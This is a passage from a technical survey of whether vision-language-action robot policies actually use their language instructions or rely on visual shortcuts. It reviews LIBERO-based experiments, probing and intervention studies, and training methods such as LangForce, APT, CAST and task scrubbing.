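The instruction made a large difference only on Goal. A policy that guessed one of the ten Goal tasks and carried it out perfectly would succeed 10% of the time, almost exactly the measured rate.

This is the context-blind comparison from the theory of mutually exclusive tasks, and it mainly tests the benchmark. A high score without instructions shows that the benchmark doesn't measure whether a policy follows them. It doesn't show that the normally trained policy ignores them, because that policy is a different network with different weights. The low score on Goal, however, implies that the normal policy used its instructions to reach 97.4%.

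Even so, the policy may have needed only a label for the task. In *What Are We Actually Benchmarking in Robot Manipulation?*, Jiang, Tan and colleagues (2026) trained a small policy, with about 90 million parameters, that could not process language. Instead of an instruction, it received a learned code for each task, looked up by number. It succeeded on 98.8% of LIBERO-Goal episodes, within one percentage point of the best published result. A VLA could treat each of the ten instructions as such a code, so we can't tell from its score whether it understood the words.

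In a third experiment, Lian and colleagues trained on two large collections of real robot recordings, BridgeData V2 and Fractal. The final training loss was 0.13 without instructions and 0.08 with them. They consider these losses comparable and conclude that visual shortcuts exist even in varied data. In SimplerEnv, a simulation that looks different from the recordings, the policy trained without instructions almost never succeeded, while their standard model, trained with instructions on the same two collections, succeeded 55.2% of the time. This shows that a vision-only policy transfers badly to new surroundings, and it is evidence that the standard model had not become vision-only.

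### Empty prompts

*Not All Features Are Created Equal* (Grant, Zhao and Wang, 2026) tests five trained VLAs, with 450 million to 7 billion parameters, by removing the instruction only at test time. The table gives their success rates with the correct instruction and with an empty one. A dash marks combinations the paper doesn't report.

| Model | Object | Spatial | Long | Goal |
|---|---|---|---|---|
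| OpenVLA-OFT | 100% → 96.0% | 92.0% → 58.0% | – | 98.0% → 12.0% |
| GR00T N1.5 | 93.0% → 70.0% | – | 83.0% → 67.0% | 97.0% → 0% |
| X-VLA | 100% → 60.0% | 98.0% → 48.0% | 87.6% → 28.0% | 94.0% → 10.0% |
| π0.5 | 91.0% → 31.6% | 91.0% → 55.0% | 86.4% → 56.6% | 92.6% → 5.8% |
| SmolVLA | 89.2% → 0% | – | – | – |

As in the pilot experiments, the first four models did worst on Goal, where the scene doesn't reveal the task. On the other suites, the drop varied widely between models. In the Object suite, OpenVLA-OFT hardly needed an instruction to pick up the right object, whereas SmolVLA failed in all 500 episodes without one.

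SmolVLA's behaviour clearly depended on its prompt, which seems to contradict the claim that VLAs ignore language, but it may not have used the prompt to choose the object. An empty prompt may disrupt the policy simply because it never received one in training. In a small follow-up, SmolVLA also failed with a single token and with irrelevant text. Another version of SmolVLA, trained on the Meta-World tasks, succeeded on the easy tasks 82% of the time with an empty prompt, compared with 85% with the correct one.

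In *Encoded but Not in Control*, Jiang, Cao and colleagues (2026) provide a way to separate the effect of an unfamiliar instruction from the effect of missing information. They replaced the object names in LIBERO instructions with random nouns, keeping the sentence form. Tasks in the Object suite differ only in which object the robot must pick up, so the altered instruction no longer identifies the task. π0.5 still succeeded 96.6% of the time, versus 98.2% with the original instruction. When they replaced the whole instruction with an unrelated sentence, success fell to 64.9%. Neither prompt named the right object, so most of that drop must come from the unfamiliar sentence rather than the missing information.

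Success with an empty prompt is therefore strong evidence that a policy can choose the task from the scene, but failure is hard to interpret. The measurements also vary between experiments. *When Vision Overrides Language* (Fang, Feng and colleagues, 2026) reports that π0.5 succeeded 56.6% of the time on Object with an empty prompt, 25 percentage points more than Grant and colleagues found. For OpenVLA-OFT, it reports 98.2%, almost the same as their result.

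### An instruction that is encoded but not followed

A policy can ignore an instruction even when information about it reaches the network's late layers. Grant and colleagues trained linear probes, which are simple classifiers, on VLAs' internal activations. In the late layers of every VLA, a probe could identify the category of prompt, such as correct, empty or negated, with over 99% accuracy, even in settings where changing the prompt hardly changed the robot's behaviour. When told not to do the task, π0.5 did it in 29 of 30 episodes, compared with 26 of 30 with the normal instruction.

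Telling an empty prompt from a full sentence is easy, however, and doesn't require information about which object the sentence names. Jiang and colleagues used a more specific probe, which recovered the name of the requested object almost perfectly from π0.5 and GR00T N1.7, before and after they fine-tuned the models on robot tasks. But they trained the probe on the average of the activations at the instruction's own words, where it would be surprising if the name had disappeared. Its presence there doesn't show that the part of the model that produces movements can use it.

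Interventions provide better evidence. Grant and colleagues gave policies no instruction and edited their activations at the positions where the instruction would be. In four of the five architectures, the right edit restored the choice of goal, while random edits and edits for the wrong task did not. Chen and colleagues tested π0.5, which uses stored activations to produce movements. They replaced these with activations computed from another task's first image and instruction. The arm ended nearer the other task's object in 109 of 200 episodes, compared with none of 200 without the replacement, but it never completed the other task. The activations can control the choice of target, but those in Chen and colleagues' experiment carried visual information as well as language.

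Jiang and colleagues found that changing the instruction did alter the movements that the network predicted in its intermediate layers. The change was usually too small, or of the wrong kind, to send the arm to a different object. "Encoded but not used" is therefore slightly too strong a description.

### Asking for something else in the same scene

When the instruction is replaced with a different, feasible one, the policy can do either the scene's usual task or the new one. Fang and colleagues built LIBERO-CF, a benchmark of 50 such instructions, from the scenes of LIBERO. In the Spatial part, the new target is an object that was only in the background during training, and in the Object part, it is a different object from the usual one. The Long part has tasks with several steps, and the last part adds objects absent from fine-tuning.

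They recorded whether the gripper touched the requested object and whether the robot completed the request. They also recorded the same two outcomes for the scene's original task, which a simple success rate would miss. Averaged over the four parts, the results were:

| Model | Touched requested object | Touched original object | Completed request | Completed original task |
|---|---|---|---|---|
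| OpenVLA-OFT | 4.7% | 83.6% | 0.4% | 78.6% |
| π0 | 28.8% | 63.0% | 9.6% | 45.0% |
| π0.5 | 30.8% | 65.6% | 13.2% | 60.9% |

In more than three quarters of the episodes, OpenVLA-OFT completed a task that nobody had requested. These failures came from selecting the wrong task, not from a lack of motor skill.

Some failures could still be due to a lack of skill, since the policy had never been trained on the new request in that scene. To check, Fang and colleagues removed the original task's object from the Spatial scenes and gave the same requests. Success rose from 20% to 40% on average, and from 24.4% to 54.4% for π0.5. Many of the earlier failures therefore happened because the familiar object was available. The remaining failures may be due to missing skills, misinterpreted requests, or other features of the scene.

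Jiang and colleagues found the same preference when they requested other objects in LIBERO-Object. π0.5 approached the original object in 86.5% of trials and the requested one in 13.0%. GR00T N1.7 approached the original in 96.5% and the requested one in 1.3%. On real robots in six scenes, π0.5 approached the original object in 80.8% of trials and GR00T N1.7 did in 94.2%. Two policies that also learn to predict future video frames did no better in simulation, so learning how a scene will change doesn't by itself make a policy follow instructions.

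### When the instruction overrides the camera

A wrong movement after a changed instruction doesn't always mean that the policy ignored the instruction. In *Seeing Is Not Reaching*, Zhang, Li and colleagues (2026) asked six VLAs for a different object in familiar LIBERO-Object scenes and recorded where the gripper first closed. They distinguished between closing at the location used in the scene's original task and closing where the requested object had stood in its own training scenes. The requested object was in full view at a third location.

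| Model | Episodes | Scene's original place | Requested object's training place | Requested object | Elsewhere |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenVLA-OFT | 100 | 100 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| TurboVLA | 100 | 100 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| SmolVLA | 200 | 167 | 30 | 0 | 3 |
| π0 | 200 | 0 | 197 | 0 | 3 |
| π0-FAST | 200 | 3 | 191 | 0 | 6 |
| π0.5 | 200 | 36 | 157 | 2 | 5 |

The models went to the requested object in only two of the 1,000 episodes, and they failed in two ways. OpenVLA-OFT, TurboVLA and SmolVLA moved according to the scene rather than the instruction. The three π models changed their movement when the instruction changed, but went to a remembered location instead of looking for the object. Zhang and colleagues call this an instruction shortcut.

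The instruction shortcut is the reverse of task memorization. The policy's output depends on the context, so I(Ŷ;C|X,θ) is well above zero, but the policy makes too little use of the query input. The same data allow both shortcuts. Chen and colleagues point out that in LIBERO the instruction usually identifies the task, and so does the scene, except in the Goal suite. If the milk were always in the same place when the instruction was "pick up the milk", a policy could memorize that place for that instruction, which would be close to learner overfitting.

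SmolVLA's row also helps explain why it failed with empty prompts. In most episodes it needed some instruction to act properly, but went to the same place when the instruction named another object. The two teams may have used different fine-tuned versions, so the comparison isn't exact. Still, a policy can depend on the presence of an instruction without depending much on its content.

Zhang and colleagues then looked for the cause in π0.5, where the instruction can influence movement by two routes. In the first, the network's image representations use the instruction to mark the named object, and the part of the network that produces movements reads those representations. In the second, that part reads the instruction directly. In 200 episodes where the requested object had swapped places with another, the unmodified policy reached the moved object 29 times. Blocking the route through the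 image reduced this to 0, and blocking the direct route raised it to 64. So the policy could partly locate the object, but the direct route steered the arm towards the old location. In the original scenes, where both routes steer the arm to the same place, the policy without the direct route still reached the object in 199 of 200 episodes.

These findings are hard to reconcile with Jiang and colleagues' finding that π0.5 mostly went to the scene's original object. The layout may explain part of the difference. In training, every requested object in LIBERO-Object stood at one of only two positions. If the new object and the original one share a training position, an arm that follows the instruction shortcut will pick up the original object and appear to follow the scene. But if the objects are split about evenly between the two positions, shared positions would explain only about half of the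 trials. Differences between the fine-tuned models or between the chosen requests may account for the rest.

Chen and colleagues also found both shortcuts. They classified 381 episodes in which they had changed π0.5's instruction or the scene. The robot repeated the original task in 200, performed another task from training in 59 and combined familiar tasks in 5. It did what the change required, at least approximately, in 101. The robot switched to another task most often on Goal, in 44 of 120 episodes. All the Goal tasks share a scene, so a policy that ignored the instruction would have been unlikely to switch.

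### Different models, same data

Since the data allow both shortcuts, which one the policy learns must depend on the model and its earlier training. Gerigk, Aspuru-Takata and colleagues (2026) tested this in *When Listening Becomes Easier* with two LIBERO-Spatial tasks. They recorded each task from a different camera angle, so the angle identified the task in training. At test time they paired each instruction with the other task's angle and counted how often the policy attempted the task that matched the angle.

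SmolVLA never followed the angle. When Gerigk and colleagues replaced its vision-language model with others and trained on the same data, most of the new versions followed it. The version with PaliGemma, the model inside π0, was the most susceptible. The version whose vision-language model had the best average on general benchmarks also followed the angle often, so general ability doesn't protect against the shortcut.

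They also blocked individual inputs to the action part, layer by layer. In the early layers, the image moved the network's internal state towards the task that matched the camera angle. In SmolVLA, later layers used the instruction to correct this, while in π0 the correction was weak or absent. A policy with a low shortcut rate can still follow instructions poorly, because it can fail at both tasks. SmolVLA resisted the camera-angle cue, but in experiments by Zhang and colleagues, where the cue was the layout of objects, it mostly followed the scene.

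### Making a changed instruction a fair test

Changing the instruction tests a trained policy more directly than leaving the prompt empty, because the policy still receives a normal sentence and has a feasible alternative to the old task. If the robot carries on with the old task, the instruction didn't control its choice. If it does something new, the instruction had an effect, but the experimenter still has to check whether the robot did what was asked. In the tests by Zhang and colleagues, OpenVLA-OFT and π0 would score about the same if only completed requests were counted, even though one followed the scene and the other followed the instruction.

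A benchmark that changes the instruction also has to pass the new one to the policy. Chen and colleagues found that the released code of LIBERO-PRO, a benchmark with altered instructions and layouts, took the instruction from the file name, which still contained the old wording, so policies received the original instruction but were scored on the new one. The maintainers have acknowledged the error. With the correct instructions, π0.5 completed 11% to 53% of the changed tasks, depending on the suite. To confirm that the tasks were possible, Chen and colleagues wrote a program that read the instruction and was given the position of every object. It completed 90 of 100 episodes in the Object suite, where π0.5 completed 11%.

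Even a policy that needs its instructions may fail on new ones. Guo and colleagues trained policies on 75 tasks that share six types of scene, which raises the scene entropy to 3.78 bits. They scored how often the policy chose the right object, route or action, separately from how well it carried out the movement. On the training tasks, π0.5 averaged about 92% on this measure with the correct instruction and 15% with an empty one, so it had learned to use the instruction. Its average fell to 56% when objects swapped places, and to 38.5% when the layout stayed the same but the instruction combined familiar words in a new way.

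## Training robot policies to depend on the instruction

Suppose every recording from a certain kitchen shows a robot opening the fridge, with the instruction "open the fridge". A policy that always opens the fridge fits these recordings perfectly, and so does one that would open the oven on request. A training objective can favour policies whose movements change with the instruction, but the recordings still don't show how to open the oven in that kitchen.

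To make a policy follow such a request, a method must therefore get the missing information from another source. The data may include other scenes that are each paired with several instructions. The vision-language model inside the policy may already connect the word "oven" with the right part of the image. The design of the network or its training may also make the policy apply what it learned about instructions in other scenes. The methods below differ in what they change and in which of these sources they use.

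### Rewarding the information that the instruction adds

LangForce, the method of Lian and colleagues, changes the training objective. For a movement a, a camera view v and an instruction ℓ, it aims to increase the log-likelihood ratio

log [π(a|v,ℓ) / p(a|v)] = log p(ℓ|a,v) − log p(ℓ|v).

The left side measures how much more probable the movement becomes when the policy is given the instruction. By Bayes' rule, this equals the right side, which measures how much easier the instruction is to guess once the movement is known. If a scene has two equally common instructions that require different movements, the log ratio is 1 bit. If the scene determines the instruction, both terms on the right are zero. The average log ratio over the data is I(a;ℓ|v), so the ideal objective provides no reward when every scene determines its instruction.

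To estimate the ratio, Lian and colleagues add 64 learned tokens, called action queries, to the vision-language model. Only the model's output at these tokens reaches the part that generates movements. Each token can read only the tokens before it, so the order of the input determines what the queries contain. A vision-only branch puts the queries before the instruction, and a full branch puts them after it. The total loss is

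(1 − λ) L_full + λ L_vision − β L_ratio,

where L_full and L_vision are the errors of the two branches in predicting the recorded movement, λ is 0.3 and β is 0.1. The robot uses only the full branch after training.

In practice, L_ratio is

log p(ℓ|v, q_vision) − log p(ℓ|v),

where q_vision is the output at the queries in the vision-only branch, and training treats the second term as a constant. This is not the ratio in the derivation. Since q_vision depends only on the view, it can't contain information about the instruction that the view lacks. The gradient therefore rewards the network for predicting the instruction from the view, which Lian and colleagues themselves say can strengthen the visual shortcut. The theory thus doesn't fully explain the results.

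In SimplerEnv, LangForce raised the average success rate on four tasks from 55.2% to 66.5%. Lian and colleagues also tested parts of the method separately:

| Training | Success in SimplerEnv |
|---|---|
| Standard model | 55.2% |
| Standard model that also predicts the instruction from the view | 56.9% |
| Action queries only | 57.5% |
| Action queries and both branches, without the ratio term | 61.3% |
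| Full LangForce | 66.5% |

More than half of the gain came from changes other than the ratio term. Tripling β to 0.3 reduced success to 61.6%, about the same as without the ratio term. The training recordings contained some ambiguity that the method could use, since models trained on them reached a lower loss with instructions than without. But Lian and colleagues didn't vary that ambiguity, and the four tasks don't test different instructions in the same scene. One task, putting an eggplant in a basket, accounted for more than half of the total gain.

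An experiment with a real robot tests the use of language more directly. Each training scene contained several coloured blocks, so the robot needed the instruction to choose between them. Red was absent from these demonstrations, so any knowledge of the word "red" must have come from earlier training. When the instruction named a red block, LangForce succeeded in 9 of 30 trials and the standard model in 2.

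Lian and colleagues also argue that LangForce preserves the right amount of uncertainty about the instruction. On LIBERO-Goal, the loss for predicting the instruction from the view was 9.47 nats per token with LangForce and 8.51 with the standard model. But the entropy of a whole instruction chosen uniformly from ten is only ln 10, or about 2.3 nats. Both models therefore predicted the instructions very badly, and LangForce's loss is further from the true uncertainty.

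### Learning to move before learning instructions

BayesVLA, the method that Xu and colleagues introduced in *Seeing to Act, Prompting to Specify*, changes the order of training. It divides the policy into two factors:

π(a|v,ℓ) ∝ p(a|v) · L(ℓ|v,a)

The first factor describes which movements make sense in a scene, and the second describes how well each movement fits the instruction. Xu and colleagues train the first factor on images and movements, without instructions. They then freeze this part and train additional layers that take the instruction as input. For grasping, they use an existing model to propose grasps and train only the part that chooses between them. The added layers use features from CLIP, a pretrained model that matches images with text.

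Xu and colleagues argue that once the visual part is frozen, the network can reduce its error further only by using the instruction. But if every scene determines the movement and the first stage has learned this relationship, no error remains for the second stage to reduce.

Freezing could still help if the frozen features omit the details that identify the task. The instruction would then supply information that the features lack, as it does when meta-regularization restricts the query input. The instruction can add more information given the frozen features than given the full image, although Xu and colleagues claim it can't. For example, if the features were the same for every image, the instruction might be the only clue to the right movement.

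Xu and colleagues tested BayesVLA on simulated scenes with four objects drawn from a set of 25. One of the four was randomly chosen as the target, which gave the data the ambiguity that the second stage needs. BayesVLA succeeded 56% of the time with unseen objects and 60% with unseen containers, compared with 38% and 40% for π0.5. On LIBERO-Object scenes with changed instructions, it succeeded only 10% of the time, compared with 1% for π0.5. They attribute the low score to the limited variety of instructions in LIBERO.

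Later results cast doubt on both comparisons. In *APT*, which uses the same benchmark design, π0.5 scored 70% with unseen objects and 86% with unseen containers. When Chen and colleagues corrected the error in LIBERO-PRO that gave policies the old instructions, π0.5 completed 11% of the changed Object tasks, about as many as BayesVLA.

Tests of BayesVLA's components suggest that pretrained language knowledge matters. Replacing CLIP features with features from another vision-language model, Qwen2.5-VL, reduced success from 84% to 66% with familiar objects and from 56% to 48% with unseen ones. Xu and colleagues suspect that success fell because Qwen's image and text features are less closely aligned than CLIP's. Training the movement generator in one stage instead of two made a large difference only for unseen containers, where success fell from 60% to 48%.

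APT, by Xu and colleagues, applies the same order to ordinary VLAs. In the first stage, the action expert, which generates movements, learns from images alone while the vision-language model stays frozen. The second stage adds new layers and the instruction, then trains the whole network, so the first stage provides a good starting point rather than a permanent restriction.

The experiments separate the effect of the two stages from that of knowledge insulation, which stops the action expert's gradients from changing the vision-language model:

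| Training | Familiar objects | Unseen objects | Unseen containers | Unseen objects and surroundings |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| One stage | 88% | 56% | 66% | 34% |
| One stage, with insulation | 90% | 58% | 40% | 40% |
| Two stages | 98% | 84% | 92% | 58% |
| Two stages, with insulation | 96% | 74% | 90% | 62% |

*APT* attributes the problem to an untrained action expert, which learns visual shortcuts and sends back gradients that damage the model's knowledge of language. This damage does not seem to be the whole problem, because insulation, which should prevent it, helped little on its own and made performance with unseen containers worse. Two-stage training helped with or without insulation. It may work because the action expert can already reach each object by the time instructions are introduced, so most of the remaining error comes from choosing the wrong object.

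That explanation requires scenes with several possible targets. If each scene had only one, the first stage might leave no error for the instruction to reduce. Earlier large-scale training also helped the policy generalize. Without it, two-stage training still led to some generalization, but much less to unseen objects and surroundings.

Averaged over four LIBERO-PRO suites, APT completed 28% of the tasks with changed instructions and 27% of those with moved objects. LangForce completed 21% of the tasks with changed instructions but only 7% of those with moved objects, where π0.5 completed about 20%. Xu and colleagues suggest that LangForce ties movements too closely to language and suppresses the visual information needed to adapt. This resembles the instruction shortcut, in which a policy goes to where the named object was during training.

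*LA4VLA* (2026) reverses the order by first training a policy on instructions and the robot's joint positions, without images, and adding vision later. This makes the instruction informative even when the scene would normally reveal the task. Without images of the kitchen, the policy needs the words "open the fridge" to identify the task, although the joint positions may give some clues. But the policy can't learn to locate the fridge in a new image during this stage. If the fridge was always in the same place during training, the policy could memorize a movement for the instruction, so this method could also encourage the instruction shortcut.

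### Adding other instructions to recorded scenes

*CAST* (Glossop, Chen and colleagues, 2025) adds examples to the training data so that the same view occurs with different instructions and different movements. At points where a recorded robot could have done something else, a vision-language model proposes another instruction and a simple command that would carry it out. If the robot went straight ahead, for example, the new instruction might be "turn right at the orange table" and the command "turn right". A second policy, trained only on such simple commands, then generates the movement.

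Unlike random relabelling, this keeps the meaning of the words. Glossop and colleagues justify it with a lower bound on the information that the instruction adds,

I(a;ℓ|v) ≥ H(c|v) − H(c|ℓ,v),

where c is the simple command. If four commands are equally common for a view and each instruction implies exactly one of them, the bound is 2 bits. If the original data had only one instruction and one command for that view, it was zero.

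The bound measures dependence on the instruction and doesn't require the new label to be correct. A mistaken instruction consistently paired with the wrong movement would raise the bound just as much. Eleven people judged about 70% of the generated alternatives to be correct. Many of the errors were movements that would probably have caused a collision.

Even with these errors, the added data roughly doubled success in navigation compared with a policy that had the same architecture and descriptions of the recorded routes, but no alternative instructions. With a real robot arm, success also doubled when the scene contained distractor objects. Without distractors, the two policies performed about the same. This pattern is expected if the added data taught the policy to use the instruction, since the policy doesn't need the instruction when the scene has only one plausible target.

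The method depends on what the vision-language model knows and on movements the second policy can already make. The generated movements are also short. In navigation, they cover eight steps and come without new camera images of what the robot would see along the way. Glossop and colleagues suggest this may be one reason their navigation policy often failed to return to its task after avoiding a person.

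### Making visual cues less useful

Gerigk and colleagues change the visual features instead. Their method, task scrubbing, adds a classifier that tries to identify the task from the average of the policy's visual features. The training loss is

L_action + w L_task,

where L_task is the classifier's error. The classifier learns to reduce this error, but training reverses the sign of its gradient before passing it to the visual part of the policy. That part therefore changes in ways that make the task harder to identify.

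They tested it in their experiment with swapped camera angles, comparing ordinary training with scrubbing:

| Model | Success with swapped angles | Followed the angle | Success with training angles |
|---|---|---|---|
| SmolVLA | 10% → 73% | 0% → 0% | 62% → 74% |
| π0 | 0% → 48% | 99% → 0% | 70% → 69% |
| π0.5 | 0% → 28% | 100% → 28% | 66% → 45% |

The π0.5 result averages three runs, one of which still followed the angle about 90% of the time. SmolVLA never followed the angle to begin with, so its large improvement must have another cause.

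After training with scrubbing, a new classifier could still identify the task from the image features, so the visual cue had not been erased. Gerigk and colleagues conclude that the features change too much during training for the policy to rely on them, which leaves the instruction as the more stable signal. Penalizing attention to the image was much less effective. With this penalty, π0 still followed the camera angle 68% of the time and succeeded only 3% of the time.

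These results are consistent with the limit on unambiguous data, even though the camera angle fully determined the task in training. The policy had already practised both tasks, each with its own instruction, and only had to perform them from a different angle. Two rules fit the training data equally well, one based on the instruction and one on the angle. Scrubbing favours the instruction rule because it is based on the assumption that visual features which predict the task shouldn't determine the choice of task.

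The assumption was correct here by design, but it can be wrong. If only one of two tasks involved a drawer, and the drawer appeared only in that task's scenes, its presence would identify the task, but the robot would still need to see the drawer to open it. All the experiments used just two tasks, so they don't show how well scrubbing works with many.

The researchers also used the swapped combinations to choose w, selecting for each model the value that gave high success on them in one run. The method therefore used some information that the training data lacked, and Gerigk and colleagues say that choosing w without it remains an open problem.

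### Strengthening the instruction at run time

The guidance method of Fang and colleagues works on policies that have already been through training. At each step it computes one movement with the instruction and one without it, then exaggerates the difference:

a_guided = a_without + ω(a_with − a_without)

Setting ω to 1 gives the usual policy. Suppose the policy would move the arm 10 cm to the right without an instruction and 6 cm to the right with one. At ω = 1.5, it moves 4 cm to the right, and at ω = 3, it moves 2 cm to the left. The method only amplifies the difference between the movements with and without an instruction, so ω has no effect if the policy ignores the instruction completely.

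The movement predicted without an instruction can come from the same policy with an empty prompt or from a separate vision-only policy. On Fang and colleagues' benchmark of changed instructions, π0.5 completed 13.2% of the requests without guidance, 16.8% with the empty prompt and 21.7% with the separate policy. The separate policy also reduced how often π0.5 completed the original, now wrong, task from 60.9% to 36.2%, a much larger change than the gain in completed requests. OpenVLA-OFT, which hardly responded to changed instructions, improved only from 0.4% to 2.1%, even at ω = 3.

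Fang and colleagues also measured how guidance interacts with new data. They fine-tuned π0.5 on 20 demonstrations of the usual task in each real-world scene, plus zero, one or two demonstrations of each alternative. The table adds up the successes on four alternative tasks, with ten trials each:

| Demonstrations of each alternative | Without guidance | With guidance |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 3 of 40 | 8 of 40 |
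| 1 | 8 of 40 | 20 of 40 |
| 2 | 22 of 40 | 30 of 40 |

Without demonstrations of the alternatives, the policy succeeded only at putting a cup on a plate. Guidance raised its successes on that task from 3 to 8 out of 10 but left the other three tasks at zero. With one demonstration of each alternative, guidance helped on all four tasks. The sample is small, but the results support Fang and colleagues' view that guidance can only bring out a skill the policy already has.

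*Breaking Lock-In* (2026) studies policies that learned many objects and skills in pretraining and were then fine-tuned on a few demonstrations with a narrow range of instructions. After fine-tuning only on "pick bread", for example, a policy may take the bread even when told to pick up an apple. The proposed remedy, DeLock, also contrasts the policy's responses to different prompts at run time. The policy had already encountered apples and learned to pick things up in pretraining, so the fine-tuning data don't have to supply that knowledge.

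Amplifying the whole effect of an instruction can also amplify a mistake, such as the pull of π0.5's direct route towards a moved object's old place. Pathway-Separated Guidance, the method of Zhang and colleagues, adjusts that route and the helpful route through the image separately:

u_guided = u + k·u_image − u_direct

Here u is the direction of change the flow-matching network predicts for the movement. The program estimates u_image and u_direct by blocking each route and measuring how much u changes. The value of k sets how strongly the program amplifies the useful route. In LIBERO-PRO tests that moved the requested objects in the Object suite, this amplification raised π0.5's success rate from 16.6% to 40.8% without any training. APT, which required retraining, reached 24% on this kind of test.

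The improvement depends on whether the policy can connect the object's name with its new position. In π0.5, attention from the name to the moved object was 6.4 times the average for the image. In π0, that attention was close to average, and blocking either route never made the arm reach the moved object. π0 had already lost this ability before fine-tuning on LIBERO, although both policies started from the same vision-language model.

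## How the number and overlap of goals matter

Suppose a robot trains in several scenes on several equally frequent goals. Each goal requires different actions, and the policy receives the goal as a separate input. How much the policy needs that input depends on how the goals are spread over the scenes:

| Training data | Uncertainty about the goal, given the scene | Best score without the goal |
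|---|---|---|
| 10 scenes, 10 goals, one per scene | 0 bits | 100% |
| 10 scenes, 10 goals, two per scene | 1 bit | 50% |
| 10 scenes, 10 goals, all ten in every scene | 3.3 bits | 10% |
| 1,000 scenes, 1,000 goals, one per scene | 0 bits | 100% |
| 1,000 scenes, 10 goals, one per scene | 0 bits | 100% |

The first three rows have the same ten goals and differ only in overlap, the number of goals that share a scene. LIBERO-Goal corresponds to the third row because its ten tasks share one scene.

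In the last two rows, the data contain many more goals or scenes, but a policy that ignores the goal can still score 100% by storing a longer list of which goal goes with each scene. Storing one of ten goals for each of ten scenes takes about 33 bits. For 1,000 scenes, it takes about 3,300 bits with ten possible goals and about 10,000 with 1,000. A longer list takes longer to learn, and in Nguyen and Reddy's experiments this delay gave the network time to learn to use its context. But extra scenes lengthen the list only if they really differ. If the 1,000 scenes are views of the same ten kitchens, and each kitchen has one goal, the list has only ten entries.

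When goals overlap only partly, a policy can solve the training tasks using only part of the goal input. Suppose there are ten goals, with goals 1 and 2 sharing one scene, goals 3 and 4 sharing another, and so on. A policy can then solve every training task using only the scene and whether the goal's number is odd or even. If given goal 5 in the scene for goals 1 and 2, it would carry out goal 1. Its output depends on the goal input, and it scores 100% in training, but it has learned only 1 bit of what the input means. If all ten goals appeared in every scene, the policy would have to distinguish all ten to solve the training tasks.

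Rajendran and colleagues likewise added conflict without adding classes, by shuffling labels within fixed groups of image classes. This shuffling produced most of MAML's gain on Mini-ImageNet.

### Diversity and overlap between sets of recordings

Large robot datasets combine recordings from many laboratories, so their scenes and goals come in clusters. Xing and colleagues analyse how much one factor in such a collection reveals about another. Let u be the instruction, for example, and v the camera viewpoint. They measure the link between them by normalized mutual information:

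Ī(u,v) = 2 I(u;v) / (H(u) + H(v))

This is 0 if the factors are independent and 1 if each determines the other.

Their first proposition concerns two equally large subsets that have no viewpoints and no instructions in common. Within each subset, viewpoint and instruction are independent. Then

Ī(u,v) = 4 / (D + 4),

where D, the diversity, is the sum of four entropies: those of u and v in each subset. If each subset has two equally common viewpoints and two equally common instructions, each entropy is 1 bit, D is 4, and Ī is 0.5. With only one viewpoint and one instruction per subset, D is 0 and Ī is 1. With eight of each, Ī is 0.25.

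In all three cases I(u;v) is 1 bit, because the viewpoint always identifies the subset. Having more instructions per subset lowers the normalized value because it raises H(u|v), the uncertainty about the instruction once the viewpoint is known. H(u|v) is 0 bits with one instruction per subset, 1 bit with two and 3 bits with eight. A policy needs the instruction to resolve this remaining uncertainty, as in the table of scenes and goals.

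The second proposition allows the subsets to share values:

Ī(u,v) ≤ 1 − D / (D + 4 − O)

The overlap O is the sum, across both subsets, of the probabilities of the viewpoints and instructions that occur in both, so it ranges from 0 to 4. If the two subsets in the example share one of their two viewpoints and one of their two instructions, O is 2 and the bound is 1/3, while the actual value is 1/6. If they share all their viewpoints and instructions equally, both the bound and the actual value are 0.

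However, the bound fails when the shared values are common in one subset and rare in the other. Suppose both subsets contain the same two viewpoints and the same two instructions, but one subset uses the first of each 99% of the time and the other uses the second of each 99% of the time. O is 4, so the bound is 0, but Ī is about 0.86. The formula counts a few shared examples as full overlap even though the viewpoint still predicts the instruction almost perfectly, so how often the overlap occurs also matters.

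### What Open X-Embodiment contains

Xing and colleagues counted 182,158 tasks in Open X-Embodiment. Only 165 of them occur in more than one of its datasets, and only 3.7% of the pairs of datasets have any task in common. These figures probably understate the overlap, because many instructions in different datasets describe the same few actions, such as picking up, putting down, opening, or closing an object.

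The images differ more clearly between datasets, but within each dataset they vary far less than in ordinary image collections.

Some datasets split into separate clusters, which don't always give a clue to the task. In Language Table, the lighting changed occasionally, but independently of the task. In Berkeley Autolab UR5, the task and people's activity in the background both changed over time, which linked the two. CMU Stretch consists of separate scenes with different tasks, which is close to the case in the first row of the table.

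Three policies trained on the collection behaved as this structure suggests. In a simulator, Xing and colleagues told them to put a spoon on a towel, a task from one dataset. All three consistently picked up a Coke can instead, a task found only in another dataset. This shows that the policies followed something other than the instruction, but the researchers did not determine which visual features were responsible.

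### Moving the camera and adding an object

To test diversity and overlap directly, Xing and colleagues built small training sets from LIBERO-Spatial. The two halves of each set combined different ranges of camera viewpoints with different object positions and their instructions. At test time, they swapped the viewpoints, so a policy that had linked the viewpoint to the task would do the wrong task.

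They varied the spread of viewpoints within each half, the distance between the two ranges, the number of object positions in each half (from one to five), and whether the positions of the two halves were intermingled. They tested MiniVLA, a small VLA trained from scratch; π0, which was pretrained on large robot datasets; and Diffusion Policy, which receives no language instructions. More variety within the halves and less distance between them generally reduced reliance on the shortcut. In several cases, success with swapped viewpoints rose from zero. The policies first stopped following the viewpoint and only later learned to do the right task. More object positions didn't help Diffusion Policy, probably because it had no instruction to use instead of the viewpoint.

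Another of their experiments shows that more variety can also hurt performance. The training set had ten tasks. With two viewpoints, each shared by five tasks, MiniVLA had some success in the swapped tests. When each task got its own viewpoint, success fell to zero. The viewpoint alone now identified the task, so the instruction was unnecessary during training. The uncertainty about the task given the viewpoint had fallen from log₂ 5, or 2.3 bits, to zero.

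The team also fine-tuned π0 on a real robot arm with two cameras. The first camera recorded only one instruction and the second only another. In tests with the cameras swapped, the robot succeeded 20% of the time. People also scored how strongly it followed the camera instead of the instruction:

| Training data | Followed the camera (0 to 1) | Success with swapped cameras |
|---|---|---|
| One instruction per camera | 0.6 | 20% |
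| Plus a third object, recorded from both cameras | 0 | 75% |
| Plus generated images from the other camera's viewpoint | 0.15 | 55% |

The generated images showed each original task from both viewpoints, so they covered the swapped combinations. The recordings of the third object didn't, so a policy could have fitted the recordings by using the instruction only to recognize the third object and otherwise following the camera, much like the policy that distinguishes only odd and even goals. The robot didn't learn that rule. A small amount of overlap apparently led it to use the instruction more generally than the data required.

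Adding the third object raised both the total number of goals, from two to three, and the number per camera, from one to two. A third object seen only by a third camera would have separated these effects, but the experiment didn't include one. In the simulated experiment with ten viewpoints, the number of tasks stayed the same, so its results suggest that overlap is the important factor.

### Training on many goals at once

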